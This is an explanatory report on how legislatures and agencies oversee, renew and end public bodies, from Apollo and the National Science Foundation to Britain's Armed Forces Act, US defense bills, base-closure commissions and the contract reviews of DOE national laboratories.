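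The coalition protected the project from sudden changes in funding, but it weakened oversight, because some overseers benefited from the spending. In January 1967 a fire in a spacecraft on the launch pad killed three astronauts. President Johnson let NASA investigate itself, and Congress agreed to wait for the result. The investigators blamed shoddy engineering by both NASA and the contractor, North American. Members of Congress then heard of a harsh 1965 internal review of North American. Webb had not known about it, because each layer of management had softened the message before passing it up. He eventually showed the review to Congress, but only in closed session.

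NASA reached the end state in July 1969, when the Apollo 11 crew returned. *NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo*, published by NASA, dates the decline in the agency's budget to fiscal 1966, after President Johnson's advisers had warned that the Vietnam War and his social programs were raising the risk of inflation. An ambitious program after Apollo had little support outside the agency. Adjusted for inflation, the space budget in the 1970s was about a third of its peak.

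Five more crews landed on the Moon by the end of 1972, and science became a growing part of their work. NASA wanted another goal on the scale of Apollo, such as a space station or a flight to Mars, but no president would commit to one. In 1972 President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle, which Lambright calls the minimal option for human spaceflight, chosen to keep NASA going.

Apollo was a bounded project inside an agency with no planned end. After the landing, NASA still had its centers and much of its workforce, and it needed a project that would use them. The Shuttle met that need. It may also have been worth building on other grounds, but an overseer should be wary when an organization proposes a mission that requires the staff and facilities it already has.

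### The wartime research office and its successor

Bush also directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Roosevelt created by executive order in June 1941. Bush reported directly to Roosevelt. The office had few laboratories of its own and contracted with universities and companies for work on radar, fuzes, penicillin and much else. Because it existed for the war, its work would be done when the war ended, and in 1944, before the fighting stopped, Bush began planning to close it.

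Truman abolished the Office of Scientific Research and Development at the end of 1947. By then the army and navy had taken over much of its weapons research, and the Public Health Service had taken over its unfinished medical contracts. Of the four cases, it is the clearest example of a government closing an organization because its job was finished. Closing it was easier because it rested on an executive order, so Congress did not have to vote, and because its director wanted it to end.

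In July 1945, Bush gave Truman *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report that proposed a permanent agency for basic research. Nearly everyone in Washington agreed with the aim, but they disagreed for five years about who should control the agency. The Senate passed a bill for a National Science Foundation by 79 votes to 8 in May 1947, and the House agreed, but Truman vetoed it on August 6.

The bill would have given the foundation's powers to 24 part-time members, who would have had to meet only once a year. They would have elected nine of themselves to an executive committee, which would have had to meet six times a year and would normally have chosen the director. Truman could have appointed the 24 members, with the Senate's consent, but he would have had no effective way to hold them responsible afterward, and the director would have been two part-time boards removed from him.

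In his veto message (Truman Library, 1947), Truman wrote that this implied "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes". The Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out the laws, and Truman thought he could not do so through officials who did not answer to him. The director would also chair a committee to coordinate research across the government, so someone the president had not appointed would be doing part of the president's job.

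Truman also objected to a conflict of interest. The required qualifications meant that most members would work for universities and other bodies that could apply for the foundation's grants. He argued that people would suspect favoritism even if the members behaved with complete integrity. He wanted full-time officials to make the decisions, with advice from scientists.

The scientists who favored independence reasonably worried that politicians would steer money toward their own districts or toward quick results. A part-time board of experts offers some protection against that. But Truman's proposal kept the experts and changed only who made the decisions, and it is hard to see why experts would need to control the budget to give good advice.

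The government lost little by the veto at the time, because the bill provided no new money for research, only funds that other agencies might transfer. Truman signed a revised act on May 10, 1950, and said that it met his objections, according to the Truman Library (1950). Under the new act, the president appointed the director as well as the board. The foundation's first budget was $225,000, according to the National Science Foundation's *Important Historical Dates*. In the meantime, the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission had become major sponsors of university science.

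### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to sequence all human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy ran the American part, and laboratories in several other countries contributed. Congress funded the American work through the two agencies' ordinary budgets. The agencies published joint plans with targets that outsiders could check, such as how much DNA should be sequenced by a given year.

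The Human Genome Project had to define "complete" because the machines of the time could not read some highly repetitive stretches of DNA. The project aimed to cover 95% of the part of the genome that contains most genes, with no more than one error in 10,000 letters. Its leaders announced in April 2003 that they had covered about 99% of that part to the same accuracy, more than two years early and under budget. About 8% of the whole genome was still missing, and another group of scientists filled in nearly all of that gap in 2022.

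This was a sensible way to set an end state. If the project had waited for every letter, it would have run almost 20 years longer for a small part of the benefit. But the people who define "done" can choose a definition they know they can meet. It is harder to suspect the genome project of this because it published its standard in advance.

The NIH center that led the project had become the National Human Genome Research Institute in 1997. The study of genomes had no natural end, and the institute continued after the sequence was finished in 2003. It published a new research agenda in the month of the announcement, and by September it had started a project to find out what the parts of the genome do.

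### How long government agencies live

Three of these four efforts led to or left behind a permanent agency, which fits the old belief that government agencies never die. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested that belief in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85%, still existed in 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached a very different result. He used the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, although his article gives the figure as 62%.

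The gap is even wider when measured as a yearly rate. Kaufman's agencies disappeared at about 0.3% a year. Lewis's 426 agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, and 251 of them were terminated, a rate of about 3.8% a year. If that rate stayed constant, about one agency in seven would last 50 years.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the two men chose their agencies. Kaufman left out any agency that was founded after 1923 and closed before 1973, so he missed the short-lived ones. Suppose a government founds ten agencies a year, of which five close after five years and five last forever. After 50 years it has 250 permanent agencies and 25 short-lived ones. Someone who lists all 275 and comes back 50 years later will find 250 of them, a survival rate of 91%, even though half of all agencies founded close after five years. Kaufman acknowledged that his selection leaned heavily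 toward survivors.

He also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be less likely to be terminated than independent ones. Lewis defined termination broadly. He counted an agency as ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had changed, even when some staff and work continued elsewhere. By that definition the Atomic Energy Commission ended in 1974, though the government kept making nuclear weapons.

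The two results are compatible because organizations, especially young ones, close fairly often, but their work is much harder to end. Lewis's figure is therefore less encouraging than it looks for an overseer who wants to stop an activity.

Lewis also found that an agency's risk of ending was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. Agencies that Congress created were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. His estimates imply that agencies designed to be temporary ended at three to four times the rate of others. However, he left out research institutions, so his figures provide little evidence about laboratories.

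Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied the same period and found that an agency's risk of being closed rises at first and peaks about five years after the agency starts. They argue that politicians need time to learn whether an agency is any good. Their model also predicts that politicians will close fewer agencies when money is tight, because closing one costs money.

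*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) studied 63 federal organizations from President Roosevelt's first term. Just over half disappeared within 12 years, but 16 still existed in 2007. The eight set up to relieve poverty and unemployment lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. Most of the organizations that closed did so under a Democratic president and Congress, so hostile successors cannot be the main reason they closed. An emergency body can end when the emergency does, at least if its task is narrow enough for people to notice when the task is finished.

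### What a permanent body inherits

The atomic case suggests that when a temporary effort becomes permanent, the new body tends to inherit the oversight designed for the emergency unless a new law replaces it. The four cases only partly support this.

The 1946 act replaced military control with a civilian commission, but it also made several wartime practices permanent. The president could exempt the commission's actions from the laws on government contracts. The commission could receive whatever sums were "necessary and appropriate", and Congress could let it account for part of the money simply by certifying that the spending was proper. Secret information went to one small group in Congress, much as it had during the war. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, in their 1961 study of the joint committee, thought that the four wartime chairmen's success in keeping the secret may have influenced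 the act's drafters.

That is only a conjecture, and the Cold War could explain much of the secrecy without it. Still, the looser arrangements lasted a long time. The drafters wrote that nobody could yet foresee the effects of atomic energy and that Congress would have to revise the law from time to time, but they set no date for a revision. The commission had a permanent authorization at first. Congress began to require separate authorization for new construction in 1954, but did not extend the requirement to everything the commission did until 1963.

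Apollo is a counterexample. Webb had shielded his engineers from outside interference, but Lambright finds that this autonomy did not last much beyond the Moon landings, though no new law ended it. The political coalition had shrunk, money was scarcer, and officials who had asked almost nothing about costs and benefits in 1961 asked a good deal about them when they considered the Shuttle. Legislators can use annual appropriations to tighten oversight without changing an agency's legal powers, if they are willing to refuse money. They were willing to do this to NASA in the 1970s, but had much less reason to do it to a nuclear weapons program in the early Cold War.

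The wartime research office avoided the problem by closing. Its emergency powers ended with it, and anyone who wanted a permanent agency had to persuade Congress and the president to agree on how it would work. That took five years, which is a real drawback, but the argument over accountability took place before the agency existed. Passing a new law does not by itself ensure accountability. The 1947 bill would have made the permanent agency less accountable than the wartime office, whose head, Bush, had answered directly to the president.

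The Human Genome Project is a weak test because it was never an emergency. It had public targets and ordinary budgets from the start. Congress wrote the NIH genome center into law in 1993, ten years before the sequence was finished, so nobody had to design oversight for a permanent institute in the months after the project ended.

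## How legislatures keep control of standing militaries

A standing army has no end state, and it can overthrow the legislature that funds it. More than two centuries ago, Britain and the United States adopted similar controls that let the army continue, but its funding or legal basis expires unless legislators vote to renew it.

### Britain's expiring army law

King James II had built up an army in peacetime without Parliament's approval. After he fled, the Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to raise or keep a standing army in peacetime unless Parliament consented. The Bill did not specify how Parliament would give its consent or how long that consent would last.

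England's Parliament began passing temporary laws on army discipline after a mutiny in March 1689, when a regiment at Ipswich refused to serve the new king, William III. Ordinary English law gave commanders no power to execute soldiers for mutiny or desertion in peacetime, so Parliament granted it in the first Mutiny Act, which lasted about seven months. Parliament kept passing Mutiny Acts, usually for a year at a time, until 1879, and the laws that replaced them also needed yearly renewal. Since the 1950s the main act has lasted five years, with a shorter vote in each year between.

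Parliament once used this power to the full. After a peace treaty in 1697, it cut the army in England to 7,000 men, far fewer than William wanted, and let the Mutiny Act lapse for several years. No later Parliament has gone nearly that far.

The current law is the Armed Forces Act 2006. If it expired, the army, navy and air force would still exist and their members would still owe allegiance to the king, but commanders and military courts would lose the power to enforce orders. Parliament renewed the act in 2011, 2016 and 2021, and in the years between, both houses must approve an order to continue it for another year. Lord Coaker, a defense minister, explained this timetable in the *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025 Debate* (2025), published in Hansard, Parliament's official record. The yearly votes attract little attention. The Commons normally debates the order in a small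 committee, according to a July 2025 debate published by Westminster Brief, though that year the whole House had the chance to discuss it.

The act was due to expire on December 14, 2026. A new bill would extend it to the end of 2031, again with yearly orders, according to a UK government memo. By late November both houses had accepted the renewal but still disagreed over other parts of the bill. In October the House of Lords had defeated the government by 259 votes to 173 to add a minimum standard for military housing (Forces News, *Armed Forces Bill*). On November 24 the Commons rejected one of the Lords' changes, Amendment 2, by 299 to 87 (Ayes and Noes, *Armed Forces Bill Lords Amendment 2*, 2026), and the bill went back to the Lords. It was still not law on November 27, 17 days before the act was due to expire (UK Parliament, *Armed Forces Bill*, 2026).

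### The two-year clause in the US Constitution

The US Constitution allows Congress to "raise and support Armies" but limits any appropriation for that purpose to two years. At the 1787 convention, Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts complained that allowing two years instead of one implied that there would be a standing army. Roger Sherman of Connecticut replied that the clause permitted two years without requiring them. He added that members of the House would serve two-year terms, and that a one-year limit could cause trouble if Congress did not meet in time to renew the funding.

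The Constitution sets no two-year limit on funding for the navy. James Madison gave the main reason in Federalist 41, an essay he wrote to win support for the Constitution. A government could turn an army on its own citizens, but it could hardly do so with warships. Ships also take a long time to build, so that limit would have been awkward for a navy.

Hamilton defended the army clause in Federalist 24 to 26. Critics wanted the Constitution to forbid standing armies in peacetime. He answered that the country needed garrisons on its frontiers, and that under a ban it could not prepare for an attack until one came. He also thought that governments would break a ban whenever they felt they had to, which would weaken respect for the rest of the Constitution. Pennsylvania had raised troops in peacetime despite the provision in its declaration of rights against keeping standing armies then.

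Hamilton thought a vote every two years was a better safeguard. Congress would have to decide again whether to keep an army, "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents". An army big enough to threaten liberty would take years to build, so a plot would have to survive several of these votes and at least one election. Hamilton expected the opposition party and the state legislatures to warn the public, and the vote gave them a regular occasion to do so. Two centuries later, McCubbins and Schwartz called this kind of oversight a "fire alarm".

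The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, doubted that this was enough. Hamilton reported one of their objections, that a president who already commanded a strong enough army could use it to get money without Congress. He replied that no president could acquire such an army in peacetime without Congress noticing. An essayist writing as Brutus argued in January 1788 that the danger came from the army as well as from politicians, since the armies of Caesar and Cromwell had overturned the governments that raised them. Brutus wanted to limit Congress to arsenal guards and necessary frontier garrisons unless an attack threatened, and to require a two-thirds vote in both houses to raise any troops in peacetime.

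Brutus's proposal would have changed the number of votes needed to keep an army more than what would happen without those votes. A bare majority can renew an army out of habit, whereas a one-third minority could have stopped Brutus's army. That would have been a strong check, but a dangerous one in a country with hostile neighbors. The US Army has never overthrown Congress, but so many other things could explain this that it is only weak evidence that the two-year clause works.

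Government lawyers have also narrowed the clause. In 1904 the solicitor general concluded that it covers only money to raise and support armies in a strict sense, not money for the equipment they use. In 1948 the attorney general relied on that opinion to let the Air Force ask for aircraft money with no time limit. Today Congress normally gives the army three years to commit its procurement money.

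### The yearly defense bills

In practice, Congress now votes on two military bills every year. The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy, approves programs and limits the number of troops. A separate appropriations act provides the money.

The cycle starts when the president sends Congress a budget request, usually in the first months of the year, with thousands of pages of supporting detail. The armed services committees question the defense secretary and the heads of the services, then draft the authorization bill. Each chamber debates and amends its own version. Negotiators settle the differences, and the president usually signs the result in December. Congress has passed an authorization act for every fiscal year since 1962, so it is one of the few large bills that members can expect to pass each year.

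The appropriations committees work in parallel and are supposed to finish before the fiscal year begins on October 1, but they seldom do. Congress then passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly holds spending at the previous year's level and prevents the Pentagon from starting new programs.

If Congress passes no authorization act, the army carries on, because the laws that establish it and govern its discipline are permanent, though some bonuses expire and most new construction cannot begin. If Congress passes neither an appropriation nor a stopgap, much of the department's work has to stop. The United States therefore puts an expiry date on military funding, whereas Britain puts one on military law. Parliament also votes on funding every year, but a government that lost such a vote would probably fall, so members of its own party rarely vote against it.

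### Does regular consent work?

The case for regular consent has three premises:

1. If the military needs a vote to continue, its leaders have to tell legislators what it is doing.
2. Legislators who know what it is doing can correct it.
3. The military will accept the correction because legislators could refuse the money.

Decent evidence suggests that a renewal brings out information. The UK Parliament lists 135 papers for the 2026 bill. Most are lists of amendments, but they also include memos on human rights and on the powers the bill gives to ministers, and letters from Lord Coaker answering questions from other members of the Lords. Still, legislators mostly learn what they think to ask about, and secrecy rules limit even that, as they did for Senator Symington. The 2026 bill would itself remove a requirement to report to Parliament on reserve forces, according to the UK government's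 *Armed Forces Bill 2026*.

Regular bills also give legislators a chance to correct problems that no government would have made time for. Opponents of flogging in the British army raised the issue each year when the Mutiny Bill came up, and in 1868 they used the bill to abolish flogging in peacetime, against the government's wishes. But legislators may not want to correct the military. Many members of the US armed services committees represent districts with large bases or weapons factories, so they may support the programs they oversee, much as the members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted more reactors.

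The premise about money is the hardest to defend, because hardly any legislature would let its army go unpaid to win an argument. Congress did so once, in 1877, when the House and Senate could not agree on whether the army should support Republican state governments in the South and adjourned without passing the army's appropriation. Soldiers went without pay from the summer until November, and many officers borrowed from banks. The troops still kept working, and that July the president sent them to put down a national railroad strike.

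Something similar happened in the fall of 2025, when a dispute unrelated to the military left the government without appropriations for 43 days. The troops stayed on duty, and the Trump administration paid them with money that Congress had provided for other purposes, including research. Some lawyers doubted that this was legal, but few members of either party wanted to stop it and be blamed for leaving soldiers unpaid. The president could pay the troops by moving funds between accounts, without taking money by force as the Anti-Federalists had feared.

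Because the bill has to pass, legislators can use it to impose any conditions they agree on, without threatening the whole army. In 1878, a year after the soldiers went unpaid, Congress used the next army appropriation to pass the Posse Comitatus Act, which still restricts the use of the army to enforce the law inside the country. Britain's 2011 Armed Forces Act made the defense secretary report to Parliament every year on how the country treats its service members and veterans. Congress made the recent changes to the Nunn-McCurdy breach rule through the authorization acts. It can even impose conditions that a president opposes. In January 2021 it overrode President Trump's veto of an authorization act that required the Pentagon to rename bases honoring Confederates.

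Threats to withhold smaller sums are also more believable. The act for fiscal 2026 held back a quarter of the travel budget of the defense secretary's office until the department gave Congress unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Suppose Pentagon leaders see a one-in-a-million chance of losing a $900 billion budget and an even chance of losing $10 million in travel money. The expected loss is $900,000 from the first threat and $5 million from the second, so the second should worry them more.

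With this reply, the argument holds, but in a weaker form. Regular consent gives legislators influence over how the military behaves, but almost none over whether it continues. It also has drawbacks. Because the bill is sure to pass, members add other measures to it that get little separate debate, such as the short extension of an expiring surveillance power that Congress added in December 2023. Reporting requirements also accumulate, and nobody reads all the reports. In 2015 Congress set an end date for many of the recurring reports it had required from the Pentagon.

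### The Quadrennial Defense Review

Yearly bills leave legislators little time to ask what the military is for. In 1996 Congress ordered the Pentagon to carry out a broad review of strategy, forces and budgets, called the Quadrennial Defense Review. The Pentagon finished the first one in 1997. In 1999 Congress made the requirement permanent, with the Pentagon to repeat the review every four years, looking 20 years ahead. Four more followed, in 2001, 2006, 2010 and 2014.

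One weakness of a fixed review interval is that a review can come due before officials have time to account for a major event. The Pentagon had written most of its 2001 review before the attacks on New York and Washington, and published it on September 30, less than three weeks after them. Officials added passages about terrorism but did not have time to redo the analysis.

Critics more often said that the review had become routine. In 2010 an independent panel led by Stephen Hadley, a former national security adviser, and William Perry, a former defense secretary, concluded that the reviews had come to explain and justify existing plans, often with only marginal changes. The people writing them worked for the department under review, and each service had programs to protect. Buck McKeon, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the 2014 review contained no real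 strategy and that he would make the Pentagon rewrite it.

Congress rewrote the requirement later that year. In 2016, before the Pentagon had done a review under the new rules, Congress replaced the review with a National Defense Strategy. The strategy is classified, with an unclassified public summary that was 11 pages long for the 2018 strategy. Secrecy may let officials be franker about priorities, but it also means fewer people can check what they wrote. Congress also set up an outside commission to assess the strategy.

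A weak review had no automatic consequences. The army kept its money and legal powers regardless of the quality of the Pentagon's analysis, so Pentagon officials had little reason to question programs that their colleagues wanted. The reviews still had some value. The 1997 review recommended two more rounds of base closures, which most members of Congress did not want.

### The base-closure commissions

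Nearly everyone in Congress agreed that the military had too many bases, but few members would accept a closure in their own district, because the job losses would fall on one town while the savings were spread over all taxpayers. Members therefore protected each other's bases. A 1977 law required notice to Congress and lengthy studies before any large closure, and the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade.

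Congress found a way around itself in 1988, on a proposal from Representative Dick Armey, and set out a fuller procedure in 1990. It worked as follows:

1. The Pentagon published the criteria it would use to choose bases, and a plan of the forces it expected to need.
2. The defense secretary proposed a list of closures.
3. An independent commission held public hearings and could add or remove bases if the secretary had departed substantially from the criteria or the plan.
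4. The president accepted or rejected the whole list, and could send it back once for changes.
5. The closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the whole list within 45 days.

The last step reversed the default, so that bases on the list closed if Congress did nothing, whereas under the old rules they would have stayed open. Members could not trade votes to save individual bases, and those who lost one were always a minority. The president could also veto a resolution against the list, so opponents of the closures would in practice have needed two-thirds of both chambers. They never came close, and in 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 to let the closures proceed. Members from affected towns could vote against the closures and tell their constituents that they had tried to stop them.

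Five rounds, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, closed more than 100 major bases. The commissions sometimes rejected the Pentagon's proposals. In 2005 the commission kept open a submarine base in Connecticut and a shipyard in Maine that the defense secretary had proposed to close. The 2005 round was much less successful financially than the earlier ones. GAO found in 2012 that its cost had risen from $21 billion to $35 billion, and that the expected net savings over 20 years had fallen by 72%, to just under $10 billion. Much of the round involved moving and combining units, which cost more and saved less than closing bases.

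The procedure worked because Congress gave up control over individual bases before anyone knew which ones would be on the list. Members who could already guess which bases would be listed had less reason to agree, and after 2005 they could also cite the high cost of that year's round. The Pentagon asked for another round several times in the 2010s, and Congress refused each time. Because a new round requires a new law, bases again stayed open by default.

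## How permanent research institutions are reviewed: national laboratories and agricultural research

Public research institutions need money from the legislature every year, but few legislators can judge whether a physics laboratory still does good physics. Governments therefore also use institutional review, a recurring check on whether an organization does its job well and should keep doing it.

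Project reviews and financial audits do not answer those questions, because a project review covers one piece of work and an audit covers the accounts. A laboratory could have all 200 of its projects on schedule and a clean audit, and still be working on problems that stopped mattering ten years ago. Neither the project reviewers nor the auditors would have had a reason to mention it.

### Who runs a national laboratory

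The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, and its oldest weapons laboratory dates from the Manhattan Project. In 2014 the 17 laboratories employed over 55,000 people and spent $14.3 billion, according to the *Executive Report* (2015) of CRENEL, a commission that reviewed them for Congress. The government owns all the laboratories but hires contractors, mostly universities, nonprofit groups and engineering companies, to run 16. DOE is supposed to decide what research it needs, and the contractor decides how to do it.

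This arrangement lets a laboratory hire scientists outside the civil service rules. It also lets the government dismiss the operator and keep the laboratory, which it cannot do with an ordinary agency. After such a change, most of the staff keep their jobs under a new employer.

### Yearly grades

DOE's Office of Science oversees ten of the laboratories and has graded their contractors under the present system since fiscal 2006. According to the Office of Science, a plan written at the start of each year sets eight goals. The offices that pay for the research grade the science, DOE's local site office grades safety, security, business systems and buildings, and headquarters grades leadership. Scores run from 0 to 4.3 and convert to letter grades, where a B+ means the contractor met expectations. The office publishes the grades, which affect the contractor's fee, whether it can earn extra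 years on the contract, and whether DOE extends the contract or opens it to other bidders.

The science scores are weighted by spending. Suppose one office pays for three quarters of a laboratory's research and gives it 4.0, while a smaller customer pays for the rest and gives it 2.8. The combined score is 0.75 × 4.0 + 0.25 × 2.8 = 3.7, an A−, so the smaller customer's low score has little effect on the grade. The largest customer probably knows the work best, but it also chose the work, so it is partly grading its own judgment.

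The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for the three weapons laboratories, uses a similar yearly plan. In NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), Triad National Security, the company that runs Los Alamos, received an overall rating of "Very Good" and 89% of its award fee for fiscal 2025. The year before, it received "Excellent" and 91%, according to Robbins's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination* (2024).

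The 2025 evaluation contains plenty of criticism. Los Alamos carried out only five of ten planned weapons experiments at one of its main test facilities, though NNSA judged that the other five mattered less. Construction projects ran late and over budget. Triad still earned 90% of the nearly $10 million attached to the weapons goal, losing about $1 million at a laboratory that spends billions of dollars a year.

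CRENEL thought the government should stop paying fees this way. It argued that the yearly scoring had led to excessive box checking and encouraged people to think the contractors cared only about profit. NASA had already moved its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which a university also runs under contract, to a fixed fee. Staff there told the commission that the change had cut bureaucracy, and that the real reward for good work was more research funding.

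### The five-year review

Yearly grades measure how well the contractor is doing. A separate rule obliges the government to ask whether it needs the laboratory at all. The 16 contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, a legal category for outside organizations that meet a long-term research need better than the government or ordinary contractors could. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how federal agencies buy things, an agency's agreement with a center can last at most five years. Before extending it, the agency must review five matters, which *FAR Overhaul* sets out in the current wording:

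- whether the agency still has the technical needs that the center serves, and how large they are
- whether another source could meet those needs
- how well the center meets them, including whether it has stayed objective and kept up with its field
- whether its managers keep it cost-effective
- whether it still satisfies the criteria for setting up a center in the first place

The agency head must approve the decision to continue or stop. If the agency no longer needs the center and no other agency takes it over, the center must be phased out.

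The Trump administration rewrote the whole regulation in 2025 and removed a good deal of it, but it kept the rules on research centers in plainer language, according to GSA, the government's central purchasing agency. Agencies adopted the new text through temporary orders. In June 2026, the White House budget office began turning the overhaul into permanent regulation by announcing the first of three batches of proposed rules (OMB, 2026).

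This review is a strong mechanism on paper because a center that fails it loses its sponsor, but the agency conducting the review also relies on the center, much as the defense secretary certifies weapons that the Pentagon wants to buy. The number of centers has fallen from a peak of 74 in 1969 to a little over 40, but most of the decline came before 1984, when the government adopted the five-year review. All 16 contractor-run energy laboratories that existed in 2015 appear in the contract list that DOE (2026) published in July.

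### Putting Los Alamos up for competition

The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 without having to compete for the contract. Around 2000 the laboratory had a series of security and purchasing scandals, and in 2003 the energy secretary announced that other organizations could bid. In 2004 the laboratory's director halted work for months after two computer disks were reported missing, though investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed.

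The university formed a company with the engineering firm Bechtel and two other firms, which won the contract and took over in 2006. The maximum fee rose from under $10 million a year to as much as $79 million, because companies expected to be paid for the risk. The government hoped that industrial managers would improve safety and security.

In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. Workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. NNSA paid the company running the laboratory only about a tenth of the $63.4 million fee available for that year and withheld extra contract years. It later reopened the contract to bidders, and Triad took over in November 2018. The grading system helped remove the operator, but it recorded the failure only after the accident.

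Triad again includes the University of California, and its other members are Texas A&M University and Battelle, a large nonprofit research organization. Five laboratories have changed operators since 2015, but at three of them a parent organization of the old operator is also part of the new one.

| Laboratory | Operator in 2015 | Operator in 2026 | Parent in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Alamos | Los Alamos National Security | Triad National Security | University of California |
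| Fermilab | Fermi Research Alliance | Fermi Forward Discovery Group | University of Chicago and Universities Research Association |
| Jefferson | Jefferson Science Associates | SURATech | Southeastern Universities Research Association |
| Sandia | Sandia Corporation | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | None |
| Savannah River | Savannah River Nuclear Solutions | Battelle Savannah River Alliance | None |

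Few organizations can run a nuclear laboratory, and Battelle alone has a share in seven of the 16 contracts, which limits how much a competition can change. A competition can still bring in new managers and new terms, and an incumbent that expects rivals to bid has a reason to behave well in the years before it.

The government can also give up that pressure. Triad's contract had a five-year base period followed by five one-year options, so NNSA could have reconsidered it every year from 2023. In 2022 NNSA exercised all five options at once, extending the contract to October 2028. It cited price, past performance and an immediate need for continuity, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Extends Triad Management & Operating Contract*. Defense Daily reported that this was the third time that year NNSA had done so for a weapons site. Triad's grades since then have affected its fee,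 but NNSA no longer has to decide each year whether to keep Triad.

### Fifty reviews of the same laboratories

The nine members of CRENEL, the 2015 commission, visited all 17 laboratories and heard 85 witnesses. They found that more than 50 commissions, panels and studies had examined the laboratories in the previous four decades. These reviews had repeatedly made much the same criticisms and recommendations, and none had led to comprehensive change.

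The commission's central finding was that DOE and many of its laboratories did not trust each other. Laboratories kept quiet about emerging problems and about their contacts with Congress. DOE responded by controlling small details, which gave the laboratories more reason to keep quiet. Congress and DOE divided one year's appropriation for nuclear weapons into 1,278 separately controlled amounts before it reached the sites. The local DOE office at the Livermore laboratory carried out more than 1,000 walk-through inspections a year, on top of its formal assessments.

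More inspection would not have helped much with this. The commission wanted Congress to replace its repeated studies with reviews of the entire system at set intervals, and wanted a standing body to check whether anyone had acted on the recommendations. It also concluded that the laboratories' value clearly justified keeping them, which many of the earlier studies had been set up to question.

The energy secretary's advisory board endorsed the commission's report (SEAB, 2016), and DOE largely agreed with it, according to *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs* (Ambrose, 2016). Congress had also arranged for a panel from two national academies to follow reforms at the weapons laboratories for several years. But some of the commission's clearest proposals have not been adopted. DOE's 2026 list shows that all 16 contracts still include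 an award or incentive fee, although Los Alamos and Sandia now combine it with a fixed fee.

The National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only one the government runs itself, is another example. The commission wanted DOE to separate the laboratory's research from its much larger contracting operation and to consider hiring an outside operator for the research. CRENEL's *Summary of Written Public Comments* (2015) includes a letter from the West Virginia AFL-CIO, a union federation, which supported many of the commission's ideas but called this one "off-base". The 2026 list still has no contractor for the laboratory.

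One reason for the poor record is that much of the advice was meant for DOE and Congress, which had ordered the reviews. They could agree with the advice and change nothing, because nobody could penalize them as DOE can penalize a laboratory contractor, by cutting its fee or giving its contract to another bidder.

### The yearly judgment on nuclear weapons

The weapons laboratories also assess each year whether the country's nuclear weapons are still safe and would still work. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. President Clinton asked for the yearly assessment in 1995, and Congress made it a legal requirement in 2002.

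Each year, engineers take apart a sample of weapons and look for signs of aging. They combine what they find with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. At Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, a red team of experts must challenge the findings. Each laboratory's director then assesses the weapon types for which the laboratory is responsible and must state whether a nuclear test is needed to resolve any problem.

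The directors report by December 1 to the secretaries of energy and defense. The military commander responsible for nuclear forces gives a separate assessment. The secretaries can add comments, but they must pass the reports to the president unchanged, and the president must send them to Congress by March 15. This unusually direct route prevents anyone from softening the directors' words the way NASA's managers softened the review of Apollo's contractor.

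The directors have conflicts of interest. Two of the laboratories designed the nuclear parts of the weapons, and all three receive money to maintain them. NNSA also grades the assessment work as part of Triad's yearly evaluation. A director who reports a defect may win funding to repair it, but might also cast doubt on the costly program of simulation and experiment that replaced testing.

The directors' record is harder to check. From the late 1990s into the 2020s they reported that no nuclear test was necessary, and they may well have been right. The military still fires missiles with dummy warheads, which tests some parts of each weapon realistically. But without nuclear tests, nobody can compare the directors' confidence in the nuclear parts with results.

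### Formula money and competitive grants in agriculture

Agricultural research has had permanent public funding for even longer. The Hatch Act of 1887 gave each state $15,000 a year for an agricultural experiment station, usually attached to a public university. The stations still receive Hatch money, now about $265 million a year. Part is divided equally among the states, and a larger part depends on their rural and farm populations. At least a quarter is for research that several states do together. States must match the federal money.

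Under this formula, a state's share does not change with the quality of its research. The Department of Agriculture therefore has a second system, in which scientists submit proposals and panels of other scientists choose the best. Its main competitive program received about $445 million in fiscal 2024. Competition rewards good ideas, but the grants usually last only a few years, and unsuccessful applicants have spent weeks writing proposals.

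It is unclear whether competitive grants produce better results than formula funding. Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson, in *Do Formula or Competitive Grant Funds Have Greater Impacts on State Agricultural Productivity?* (2006), compared states over several decades and found that formula money had done more for farm productivity. They estimated that moving money from the formula to competitive grants would lower productivity. One possible reason is that a station with steady funding can keep a breeding program going for decades and work on local problems that would not impress a national panel. But states did not receive the two kinds of money at random, so the comparison cannot settle which kind works better.

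### The Agricultural Research Service's five-year cycle

The Department of Agriculture also has its own scientists, in the Agricultural Research Service. Their work belongs to national programs on subjects such as plant diseases or food safety, and each program goes through a cycle of about five years:

1. Program leaders ask farmers, companies, other agencies and scientists which problems matter most.
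2. They write an action plan for the next five years.
3. Scientists write a plan for each project, and a panel of outside experts reviews it before the work starts.
4. The scientists carry out the research and report on it each year.
5. Near the end, another outside panel compares what the whole program achieved with the action plan, and the next cycle draws on its findings.

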